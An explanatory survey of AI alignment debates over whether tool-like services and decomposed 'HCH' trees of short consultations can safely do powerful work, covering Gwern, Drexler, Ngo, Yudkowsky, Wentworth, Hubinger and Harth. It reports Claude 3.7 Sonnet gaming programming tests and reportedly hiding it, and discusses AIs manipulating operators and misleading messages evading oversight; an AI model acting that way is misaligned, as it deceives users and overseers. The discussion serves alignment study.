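### Whether tools turn into agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of restraint will not last. A tool AI only gives people information to act on, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, the system can never become more than twice as fast while the overseer stays. The human may also stop adding anything.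 In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. For example, an image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat should seek out more pictures of cats. Systems also improve when they can decide how long to think about a problem, which part of the input to focus on, or which experiment to run next. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then needed self-play to get from professional to superhuman level. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't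 help, and it doesn't address whether anyone can control the agent.

Much of this is compatible with Drexler's scheme. Choosing training data and tuning a network are services in his sense, and he treats reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, as one way of developing them. The disagreement is mostly about human approval, where he relies on a distinction between fast tactical choices and slow strategic ones. Suppose the design work on the chip monitor takes 100 weeks, including ten that people spend reviewing and choosing. Even with infinitely fast AI, the work would still take those ten weeks. A government with a two-year deadline could easily accept that, but a company racing a competitor that had dropped the reviews might not.

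Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, thought it faced a dilemma. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gave writing those comments as an example. He needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and that impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold it while another wrote the essay.

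Ngo did not deny that an AGI might have parts, but objected to requiring that people specify or even understand what each part does and how the parts connect, because systems that learn their own internal structure usually perform better. Without that requirement, calling the parts "services" does little to make the system safer, just as calling each lobe of a human brain a service would not make the brain safer.

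Somebody or something also has to combine the services. Ngo suspected that an AI overseer able to do this for any task would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning, and would have to work over long periods to carry out complicated plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well, in which case they disagreed about how well a divided overseer would compete. The 2025 account of orchestration names the overseer and describes its place in the system, but doesn't show that it can be divided. Drexler agreed with Ngo that it is dangerous for companies to merge their services into a system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value, and he thought this threat more relevant than others.

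Yudkowsky and Soares raise a problem with the individual AI services. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that developers grow AIs by training and cannot make them docile just by wanting to. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. They cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it hid what it had done.

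Drexler accepts that such cheating is a real risk but treats it as a problem for engineering and governance. He argues that training rewards success at tasks, not survival, so an AI may reason about goals without being organised around a lasting one. The Claude example fits that account fairly well, since cheating on a test doesn't require long-term ambitions. But it is also a difficulty for his view, because the job was bounded and the model still did something its client plainly didn't want. In the monitor project, a programming service could cheat in the same way on the tamper alarm. Critics who wrote their own tests might catch it, if they weren't inclined to cheat in that way too.

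### Using services to end the acute risk period

Ngo expected unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, and doubted that governments could stop people from building such agents. Drexler answers that the world would be prepared by the time they arrived, because superhuman services would already have found the weaknesses in computer networks and other systems, and built defences on a scale that made attack pointless. His counterpart to a pivotal act is a very large programme to build defences, together with inspections that reveal threats without exposing every other secret.

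For that to work, the services have to become good enough before anyone builds an agent that can defeat them, and by 2025 the leading companies were all promoting agents. Defence also has to be possible in every field where a superhuman attacker might strike, which no way of organising the work can guarantee. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* doubted that such a deliberate organisation could respond fast enough to a hostile AGI. Another replied that the evaluation could be automated, which would solve the speed problem by removing people from most decisions.

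Drexler does not think the defenders need an AI that dominates the world, but he concedes that they "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve". He hopes analysts will prepare defensive plans now, so that leaders can adopt them if events later change their minds. In the chip monitor example, the services might deliver an excellent design on time, but it would still fail if one country with large data centres refused to install it.

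## The case that such work needs unified thinking

Christiano and Drexler organise the workers differently, but both assume that people can break the hard part of the work into pieces. Their critics doubt this, because a new concept may take one mind weeks to absorb, and a plan for changing the world may succeed only if whoever chooses each step keeps the other steps in mind. The critics also point out that firms have a strong incentive to divide problems well but often do it badly.

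### A concept that takes more than a day to learn

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a large group of short-lived helpers could not do. Yudkowsky answered that they could not invent Hessian-free optimisation, and he repeated the example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. They can choose better adjustments if they know both the slope of the error and how that slope changes in every direction. The full table of those changes, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so Hessian-free optimisation gets much of the benefit without writing out the table.

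Hessian-free optimisation had already gone out of use by 2018. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no everyday equivalent. People can get some grasp of a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. Someone who didn't understand calculus would also be very unlikely to invent one.

He then imagined many copies of one agent, which is clever but has learned little mathematics. Each copy runs for one day. This limit came from Christiano's training plan, which needed short tasks for the same reason as Ought's. Each copy starts with arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. Suppose it takes sixty days to get from arithmetic to a working knowledge of calculus. A thousand agents, one after another, supply a thousand days of labour, but each starts again at arithmetic. They can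 leave notes for each other, but a note about calculus is useful only to a reader who can learn calculus from it in a day.

Yudkowsky saw two ways for such a group to produce the method. An agent could come to understand it, though the time limit seems to rule that out. Or the agents could follow instructions that together make up a program that understands it, even though no agent does. He compared an agent in the second case to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Christiano had described people who live for a day and phone others for help, with nobody aware of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers messages in it by following rules. In the second case, the agents' good intentions would offer little protection, since they couldn't tell what the program was doing.

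Yudkowsky made the same point with the game of Go. In his example, a network's moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, runs that one for another 200, and repeats. If the original network would stop improving at some point however long it ran, the new ones will stop there too, because they get no outside information about who won the game. Amplification therefore needs a starting agent that could become very capable just by thinking for longer. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he was much less sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

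### Christiano's answer

Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. This didn't worry him, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. In the discussion that followed, he asked a sceptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, could really fail to match a single scientist's year of work on brain emulation.

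The commenter conceded that scientists with a week each would probably succeed. A scientist might need a day or two to learn what the others had found, which leaves most of the week for adding to it. But the commenter was again doubtful about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, who would have no time to catch up and could only pass along pieces of a calculation they didn't understand. On this view, the length of each worker's turn matters far more than the number of workers, because adding workers doesn't help once catching up takes longer than a turn.

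Christiano thought that even knowledge too large for any one worker could be spread across many. If people can write an idea as formal rules, many workers can each apply some of them, and an expert's intuition mostly reaches the same conclusions faster. This is a reasonable account of how a group might use calculus, but a less convincing one of how a group might invent it, because the rules exist only after somebody has had the idea.

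Christiano suggested that the group could reproduce sudden insights by generating an enormous number of candidate ideas and testing them. He recognised that this search might turn up an idea that exploited a flaw in the test, and that workers who apply rules mechanically might run a harmful process without knowing it. In both cases he hoped to divide the checking as well, because he expected it to be easier than the original problem. His approach accepts much of Yudkowsky's second possibility and tries to make it safe.

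His other answer was to run the experiment, and he wanted Yudkowsky to say in advance which tasks would count. He did not plan to use Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought people could do tasks that looked even harder to him. He expected good demonstrations, within a year or two, that trained people could divide this kind of problem into tiny pieces without becoming mere parts of a machine.

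Two years later a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano replied that they had not. He was fairly happy with progress on some physics questions, which he considered easier than Hessian-free optimisation, but it had been much slower than he had hoped. He suggested checking again in a year and, if things didn't look much better, treating that as further evidence against him. The exchange ended without a successful demonstration or an agreed task by which to judge failure.

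Language models can now use calculus and Hessian-free optimisation from the start of each call, because both are in their training data. Yudkowsky's difficulty still applies, but only to ideas that nobody has had yet and that a model can't get from the notes it receives at the start of a call. Nobody knows how many such ideas a plan to end the acute risk period would need.

### The search behind a plan

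Yudkowsky's other argument is about danger rather than ability. In September 2021 he and Ngo discussed whether an AI could do the necessary work without being dangerous. Ngo thought that AIs might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much worse at pursuing large goals over long periods. He argued that human brains evolved to survive and to compete with other humans, whereas training on mathematics or science does little to make a system good at seeking power. He thought people could use such AIs to solve alignment before anyone built the dangerous kind.

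Yudkowsky replied that the skills are too closely related. Nobody can build an AI that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, at least not by ordinary training. He thought designing nanomachines and outwitting people were similar in this way, because both require finding the few actions, out of a vast number, that lead to a particular result in a complicated world. He called this a search, and thought a strong enough search was dangerous whatever carried it out.

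He separated the search from any idea of a scheming mind by imagining a time machine that prints whatever instructions will actually lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no desires, but it will print instructions that kill its builders if those instructions lead to the most paperclips.

Ngo asked about a system that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky did not see why that would make much difference. If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, he argued, having a person retype the DNA sequence into an email to the laboratory does not make the design safer. He granted that a system that planned only for imaginary situations might be somewhat less dangerous, but one extra line of code would give it the real situation as input. He also described a one-line program that any computer could run safely, which prints a message telling Ngo to save the world. This plan is harmless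 but also useless, because the program did no search to find it.

Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, gave a version of the argument that applies directly to decomposition. Suppose someone has a plan for a start-up that will make its owner rich in almost any circumstances. The plan must include ways of noticing competitors, dealing with them and recovering from setbacks. Those instructions steer the company towards its target regardless of who wrote them or whether the writer had any goals. Soares added that a group of people and AIs who keep revising a plan together also counts as a plan in this sense, if what they do works.

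On this account, if a million separate calls produce a working method for ending the acute risk period, the search has still taken place. It was spread across the steps where somebody chose the subtasks, reviewers rejected drafts, and the integrator decided between conflicting results.

The argument also gives a reason why the thinking might have to be unified. A plan works only if its parts don't undo one another. Soares gives the example of a bad plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then trades the two apples for four oranges. Two workers who each saw only one of the trades could both approve, and only someone who saw both trades would notice the lost orange. In a large project, the integrator would have to check for such conflicts among thousands of decisions, and might end up doing the powerful planning that the division of labour was meant to avoid.

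The argument is strong against the idea that a system is safe because it only produces documents, but weaker against decomposition itself. Soares pointed out that knowing a plan is effective does not tell us what it is aimed at. That is alarming with a single trained AI, since training may give it a target that nobody chose. In a divided project, people write the instructions for each subtask and can try to choose the target themselves. Establishing that a search took place would not settle whether a million approved pieces would keep to that target.

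### Where the danger begins

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a version of the search argument. He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring them would harm people, because an acceptable plan has to respect human values, which are complicated and hard to specify. So people who ask an AI for 100 plans shouldn't expect half to be reasonable. They could try to read the plans and reject the bad ones, but they might not recognise a bad plan, and they might have to read an enormous number to find a good one.

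Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks. His list began with beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It went on to founding companies of various sizes, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Anyone who uses it therefore has to explain why curing cancer or solving alignment is more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess. One commenter suggested that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times as much.

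Ngo guessed that the argument would fail for the Riemann hypothesis as well. Yudkowsky had already treated theorem-proving as a possible exception in their 2021 conversation, so this is a weak objection to his view. He said that if a computer-checked proof of one theorem could somehow save the world, he would make that the main direction of research, but he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of mathematics. He thought science was more dangerous because a scientific AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments that distinguish between them, and people have to understand and judge its results.

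Ngo also suggested limiting how long an AI could think coherently. If developers trained it on experiments lasting a few hours or days, it might become very good at interpreting data but lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky agreed that such a limit was one of the obvious precautions, though he didn't think the precautions together would make the AI safe. He recalled a language model that was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens but worked on about 4,000. Information can also get past the limit if anything the system reads depends on what happened earlier. This is true of almost everything the system reads in a divided project, because each call works from documents that earlier calls produced.

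Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in an AI that designs nanomachines. He said the share would have to be so small that the AI never completed a thought about how to kill its operators. Short calls might help by leaving less time for such a thought, but only if the AI could not use the notes to continue it in a later call.

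Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, accepted more of Yudkowsky's argument than Ngo did but was still more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In emails published in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), he agreed that plans with a large effect on the world require this sort of search. But he pointed out that a precaution only has to work up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act needs, not on an AI of unlimited intelligence. For example, an AI that merely states plans can cause extinction only if a plan is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. He thought there was a reasonable chance that such precautions would last long enough.

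Yudkowsky replied that asking for AI systems weak enough to be safe but able to do work that saves the world was nearly always like asking for "nonwet water", and that AI for alignment research was an extreme example. Shah answered that he had called the idea plausible because Yudkowsky had earlier described something like it as one of the more plausible miracles. Shah wished more of the debate had been about whether a narrow AI could do better alignment research than people, which he thought was a major source of the disagreement. He expected AI to improve gradually, from shallow rules of thumb to deeper planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

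Soares reached a similar diagnosis. He expected AIs that rely on huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns to be too weak to save or destroy the world, and he put almost none of his effort into aligning them. He suspected that others expected such systems to be enough. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky still disagreed. Ngo accepted that a large amount of goal-directed planning is very dangerous but doubted that one could infer much from this about the systems that come first. He had earlier asked which parts of Yudkowsky's model separated superhuman chess programs from AIs able to colonise the galaxy. Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, but that one part was the ability to learn unfamiliar fields.

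### What bureaucracies suggest

Wentworth attacked decomposition more directly in a 2022 essay, which he labelled a one-sided rant. He said it gave his intuitions, which were less kind than his considered opinions. He renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and asked why anyone would expect it to work. Its defenders say that its workers, unlike real officials, would all be trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real officials are decent people trying to help, and that bureaucracies fail anyway.

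He blames a shortage of good coordination and good interfaces. Few people can keep many specialists working towards the same result, and the best of them are very expensive. It is also hard to find a place to divide a problem where the people on each side need to know only a little about the other side.

Wentworth's clearest example is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know the business, so even if they talk and both do their best, he expects the result to be much worse than the contract an owner with legal training would write alone. He had seen the same difference between product designers who could program and those who had to work through an engineer. He knows of no general solution, although anyone who found one could make a great deal of money. He also cited Ought's poor results from having programmers solve puzzles in relay.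 An engineer who read the essay agreed, based on his own experience of design teams.

Wentworth accepted that some divisions work very well, such as production lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products. He was also much more hopeful about dividing mathematics than about dividing anything that touches the real world. He objected that a plan for aligning AI by decomposition has to divide every subproblem, so one that people can't divide is enough to ruin it. This objection is weaker against a project that can leave a few hard pieces whole and give them to a person or a more capable AI, though the project would then have to make those exceptions safe in some other way.

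### Whether copies would do better

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, was also sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth had not shown that it would share the problems of firms. Economists' explanations of waste in firms and markets mostly depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, it would be hard to explain why large firms existed, since people could buy and sell their services as independent contractors. An ideal tree of copies would have shared aims and unlimited free labour, and Wei Dai asked why that would not be enough.

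Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have to find out which contributions are useful and what must be given up for each one. A commenter gave an example from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents trusted one another to be honest but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They solved the problem by charging a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that a resident took on. Each resident could then see from the price how much harm a risk posed to the others, which they could not have learned from goodwill alone.

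Wei Dai accepted this but noted that such work is only a serious obstacle if labour is expensive, and in the ideal tree it is free. Wentworth replied that firms don't spend most of their budgets on coordinators, which suggests that extra ones soon stop being useful. He admitted that managers might instead hire too few because coordinators would compete with them for influence. He also said that start-ups of about twenty people where he had worked had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though nearly everyone seemed to want the company to succeed. He added that in a large tree, persuasive but misleading messages could spread upwards even if nobody meant any harm.

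Wei Dai still thought that Wentworth was too confident or had not explained enough, and the question about free labour stayed open. That question matters less for a real project than for HCH, because a laboratory with two years to finish has to pay for each call and can't copy its human reviewers.

Shah gave several reasons why AI workers might do better than officials. They could share the organisation's aims, which he thought typical officials do not. The outside world would not force the same clumsy rules on them. They could be copies of one model, so developers would have to teach an elaborate way of working together only once, whereas a human organisation has to train every new employee. The organisation could also be far larger. If each worker can ask two subquestions, then after 100 rounds of amplification the model approximates an organisation of about 2^100 workers, or more than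 a million trillion trillion.

Wentworth found the point about training persuasive. But he thought that if the proposals depended on it so heavily, they should give it a more central place, and researchers should already be testing it on people. He was not persuaded by the point about size, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah replied in part that he had never expected very short turns to work. Before anyone had tried Ought's relay, he had predicted that the group would take over fifty times as long as a single person to solve one of the puzzles, if it solved the puzzle at all.

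By the end, Shah and Wentworth were each imagining a group made up of their own copies. Shah thought a group of Shahs would do much better than one, as long as they had time to learn and improve a way of working together. He found a gigantic group harder to picture but thought it would probably go fine. Wentworth thought a group of Wentworths would also do fine, mainly because they wouldn't use very many copies, and he agreed that a small team would be far better than one. He had also warned that most people probably believe an organisation made of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong.

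## What an ideal tree of short consultations could solve

Wentworth and Shah were arguing about groups that misunderstand each other and run out of time. In 2020 Hubinger considered the simpler case where every consultation is perfect. He used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out what HCH could solve. In this ideal case it could solve nearly anything that a computer can, but the proofs rely on the people in the tree doing very strange work.

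### Four classes of problems

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions about some input, such as whether a road connects two towns on a map. They write *n* for the length of the input and ask how quickly the work grows as *n* grows. Hubinger's results involve four classes:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.
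- PSPACE contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. The computer may run for much longer than polynomial time, because it can keep reusing the same memory.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, for example in 2^*n* steps.
- The decidable problems are those for which some program always reaches the right answer eventually, with no limit on time or memory.

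Each class includes the ones before it, and most computer scientists believe they all differ. Exponential time grows much faster than polynomial time. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is one million, while 2^*n* is about 10³⁰.

Hubinger assumes that the person in HCH can carry out any polynomial-time procedure but nothing harder. How much the person gains by consulting copies of themselves depends on what the copies can send each other. In weak HCH, they send ordinary text that is short enough to read. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers, which work like the address of a document, so a copy can refer to a whole library without having read the books. Christiano's version of strong HCH also lets a person continue an earlier conversation with the same copy.

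### A formula decided one variable at a time

Consider this statement, in which *x*, *y* and *z* can each be true or false:

For every *x* there exists a *y* such that for every *z*: (*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*).

One can think of the statement as a game in which one player chooses *y* and tries to make the part after the colon true, while an opponent chooses *x* and *z* and tries to make it false. They move in the order the variables appear, and the statement is true if the player choosing *y* can always win.

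The person at the top of an HCH tree can decide this without any clever ideas. Since the statement begins "for every *x*", they ask one copy about the case where *x* is true and another about the case where it is false, and answer yes only if both copies do. Each copy's statement begins "there exists a *y*", so it consults two further copies, one for each value of *y*, and needs only one yes. The copies at the next level do the same for *z* but need both to say yes. Every variable then has a value, and the copies at the bottom check whether the remaining formula is true.

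| *x* | *y* | Result if *z* is true | Result if *z* is false | True for every *z*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | no |
| true | false | true | true | yes |
| false | true | true | true | yes |
| false | false | false | false | no |

If *x* is true, setting *y* to false works, and if *x* is false, setting *y* to true works. Both copies on the second level therefore answer yes, and so does the person at the top.

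This tree has eight copies at the bottom and 15 people in total. A tree for *n* variables has 2^*n* copies at the bottom and 2^(*n*+1) − 1 people in total. For 40 variables, that is about 1.1 trillion copies at the bottom. If everyone in the tree worked for one minute, their work would total more than four million years. If they were all available at once, they could finish in 41 minutes. Nobody would read more than the formula, at most 40 values and two one-word answers.

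Computer scientists have shown how to translate every problem in PSPACE into a formula of this kind in polynomial time, so a tree that can decide all such formulas can solve every problem in PSPACE.

Hubinger proved the same result with a chain of people instead of a branching tree. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. Each person receives the whole tape in a message, carries out one step and sends the new tape to a copy of themselves, who carries out the next step. When the machine stops, the copies pass its answer back up the chain. This works for machines that need only polynomial memory, because their tapes are short enough to fit in a message.

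### Exponential time and beyond

A machine that runs for exponential time can fill a tape much too long to fit in any message. A commenter on Hubinger's results sketched a way around this, and Hubinger, who already had a similar proof, agreed that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP.

In this proof, people ask about a single cell at a single moment instead of sending the tape. One question might be what cell 7 contained at step 500 and whether the head was there. The head moves at most one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cells 6, 7 and 8 at step 499. The person asks three copies about those cells, applies the machine's rules and answers. The copies ask about step 498, and so on back to step 0, when the tape holds only the original input and anyone can look up the answer. If the machine always returns to cell 1 to give its verdict, the person at the top needs to ask only about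 cell 1 at the final step.

The questions stay short, because even step number 2^100 can be written in 31 digits. But the tree becomes far larger than the one for the formula. A machine that runs for 1,024 steps could require 3^1,024 copies at the bottom, a number with 489 digits. Together, these copies would ask at most about a million different questions, so a real system would work much better if it stored and reused the answers.

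With strong HCH, people can go back to the simple chain and store the tape as two strings of notes, one for each side of the head. Each note holds one symbol and a pointer to the next note. To carry out a step, a person opens the nearest note, writes a replacement and passes on the pointers, which takes the same effort however long the tape is. The chain can therefore run any program that eventually stops, so strong HCH can solve every decidable problem.

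Hubinger's results are lower bounds on what HCH can do. For weak HCH, EXP is also the upper limit, because people who send only short messages can ask only exponentially many different questions, and an ordinary computer could answer all of those in exponential time. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves the corresponding result for language models that call themselves, with each call seeing only its own text. If that text has polynomial length, a model that makes no calls stays within P, one with a fixed number of levels of calls reaches PSPACE, and one with unlimited levels reaches EXP. More elaborate ways of organising the calls cannot get further unless the tools they use are more powerful.

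Something like a pointer already works in practice. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a "symbolic handle" on texts too long for it to read. The model sees the text's length and a short extract, then writes code that cuts the text up and sends the pieces to a smaller model. On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With the handle but no further calls it scored 43.9, with one level of calls 58, and with three levels 76. But on questions about collections of computer code, it scored 66 with two levels and 58 with three. Extra levels clearly helped when the answer depended on a huge number of combinations, but did not reliably help elsewhere.

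### Why the proofs don't settle the practical question

Hubinger assumes that people carry out every polynomial-time procedure without mistakes, and that training produces a model whose answers match HCH's exactly. The model may use unlimited computation, so Hubinger can ignore how much an exponentially large tree would need.

P is also a poor description of what people can do. One commenter said they could solve small examples of problems thought to lie outside P, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the input, whereas a reviewer with half an hour can do only a fixed amount of work.

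Another reader thought the results were bad news for safety. If nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P at any useful scale, nobody can build one that behaves exactly like an ideal HCH, so arguments that the ideal is safe do not show that the systems that developers train are safe. Hubinger agreed that such arguments might not carry over, but he thought this meant researchers needed guarantees for imperfectly trained systems, not that the approach was bad.

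Some recent experiments suggest that dividing a problem makes training more reliable. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that see all the written working with models that see only the current subtask. The models that saw everything caught up on problems like those in training once they had enough data, but they failed on longer problems, where the other models stayed accurate. Seeing everything let models learn shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in the training problems. Hiding the rest of the working removed those shortcuts.

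The earlier paper by Yang, Srebro and Li included a similar test with Go on a four-by-four board. Their recursive model exactly reproduced 38.5% of searches longer than those in its training, compared with 1% for an otherwise identical model that wrote everything in one sequence. That is an impressive improvement, but it is still far from the perfect accuracy the theorems assume, even for a mechanical search whose steps the researchers had supplied.

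The most serious gap is that the proofs start with a program that already solves the problem. People in the EXP tree look up cells and apply rules without knowing what the machine is calculating, like the workers in Yudkowsky's "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Shah thought the results were a worthwhile check, much as it is reassuring that a learning method would work under ideal conditions, but he did not expect any real scheme to work by simulating Turing machines.

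Much research is difficult because nobody has a program to run yet. A commenter gave the example of estimating a wind turbine's efficiency. An AI might invent a method that needs very little computation, which would mean that the problem was never exponentially hard and people had just not found the method. Finding a reliable way to align advanced AI may be a similar problem, and someone able to run every program would still not know which one to run.

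An ideal tree can solve a problem without insight by trying every possible answer. If someone wants a proof of up to 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50, the tree can divide all the possible strings among its copies to check. There are about 10^1,699 such strings, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so a tree that people could actually run has to find good subtasks some other way.

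### Finding a decomposition and checking one

Rafael Harth's series of essays on factored cognition separates the two jobs. In Harth's model, each person has a set of statements they could consider, and each statement has a difficulty, which measures how hard it is for that person to verify. An explanation of a statement is a list of other statements and the claim that they imply it. That claim is also a statement with its own difficulty. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must therefore doubt at least one statement in the explanation.

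Harth uses this model to compare HCH with debate, a proposal in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In Harth's ideal version, one debater gives an answer and an explanation. The opponent picks a statement from the explanation, and the first debater either explains that statement in turn or ends the game. The judge then has to verify only the last statement the opponent picked. The first debater knows the answer and can choose the explanation that is easiest to check, while a person in HCH has to find an explanation that leads to the answer. Harth therefore describes ideal debate as HCH plus an oracle that supplies the right decomposition.

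The classic proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers shows the difference. Given any finite list of primes, one can multiply them and add one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are not on the list. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 is 31, a new prime. A teenager can check this argument, but someone who had never seen it might not think to ask how to build a new prime from the old ones.

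Suppose a correct answer has a million possible explanations, and only one of them is easy enough to verify. A person who can examine 100 at random has one chance in 10,000 of finding it, whereas a debater who can search them all will always find it. Harth used a version of this toy example to argue that the factored cognition hypothesis could hold for debate but fail for HCH.

Adding people would solve this toy problem, since 10,000 copies could each examine a different hundred explanations. Harth excluded such brute force because he thought no real system could imitate it. Shah disagreed. He thought that even a billion people could work quite differently from an individual thinker, and that methods closer to brute force would then become much more practical. He is right if there are a million explanations to search, but a billion people would make no practical difference to a search through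 10^1,699 of them.

Harth's other argument is that someone who works on a problem for years narrows the search by asking a question, learning from the answer and then asking a better question. If each answer increases their understanding by a fraction *c*, after *t* questions it has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)^*t*. A person in HCH who has time for 20 questions and gains 10% from each would finish with about seven times their initial understanding. Someone who works alone might gain only 0.01% from each question, but after 100,000 questions their understanding would have grown by a factor of about 22,000.

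The person in HCH could ask a copy which question to ask next. Harth doubts that this helps much, because choosing a good question usually requires knowing what the earlier answers revealed. Harth acknowledges that the model is crude, since real progress comes in jumps. It also doesn't account for how much understanding a copy can put into its answer. Still, it gives a plausible reason why a million short consultations might achieve less than we would expect from the total hours.

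AI systems can learn some of the skill of dividing a task. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model handling long documents, focusing on how the larger model explored the text and delegated the pieces. The small model's scores on four other tasks rose by a median of 28%. But dividing a long document is much easier than finding the right questions in a field where nobody knows the answer, because the document already exists and the model can look through it for places to divide it.

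### Insight and long immersion

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a hard case for any scheme that relies on written steps. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and often could not explain where they came from. Other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) grants that people can verify his results by breaking them into steps, but doubts that this method could have produced them.

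In one story, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The puzzle asks for *n* and for the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, and anyone can confirm that both sides add up to 20,706. A tree of people could find it by brute force, with one copy checking each of the 451 possible streets. Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that produced the solutions for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer would be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then it came to him.

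Christiano had hoped that HCH could come to know whatever an AI under its supervision knew, using not much more resources than running the AI took. An AI that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did would test that hope. One commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how the AI reasons and then reproduce the reasoning. They thought this was possible but could take vastly more resources than running the AI, because it might require new theories of why the AI's methods work. Someone else suggested that HCH could reject any reasoning it could not understand within a fixed budget. That would be safer, but it would rule out the most original work. A commenter on another copy of the Ramanujan post objected that his thinking was probably not so different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system able to imitate today's best should be able to imitate him.

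That reply helps only if the tree contains people who already think like leading mathematicians. It doesn't explain how a tree of beginners could acquire the intuition that experts develop over years. In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), someone asked what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could consult ten others. About 1.1 billion people would do three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that, with pointers, the tree could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is not long enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked what people at each level would do all day, but nobody answered. Yudkowsky raised the same doubt with Hessian-free optimisation. The complexity results do not resolve it, because they let people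 follow rules instead of learning the subject.

### Which messages reach the top

Wentworth gave an example of how a misleading message could spread up a large tree. Someone far down might ignore their own question and instead report, with a compelling argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the person above finds it convincing, they pass it on, so more persuasive messages travel further whether or not they are true.

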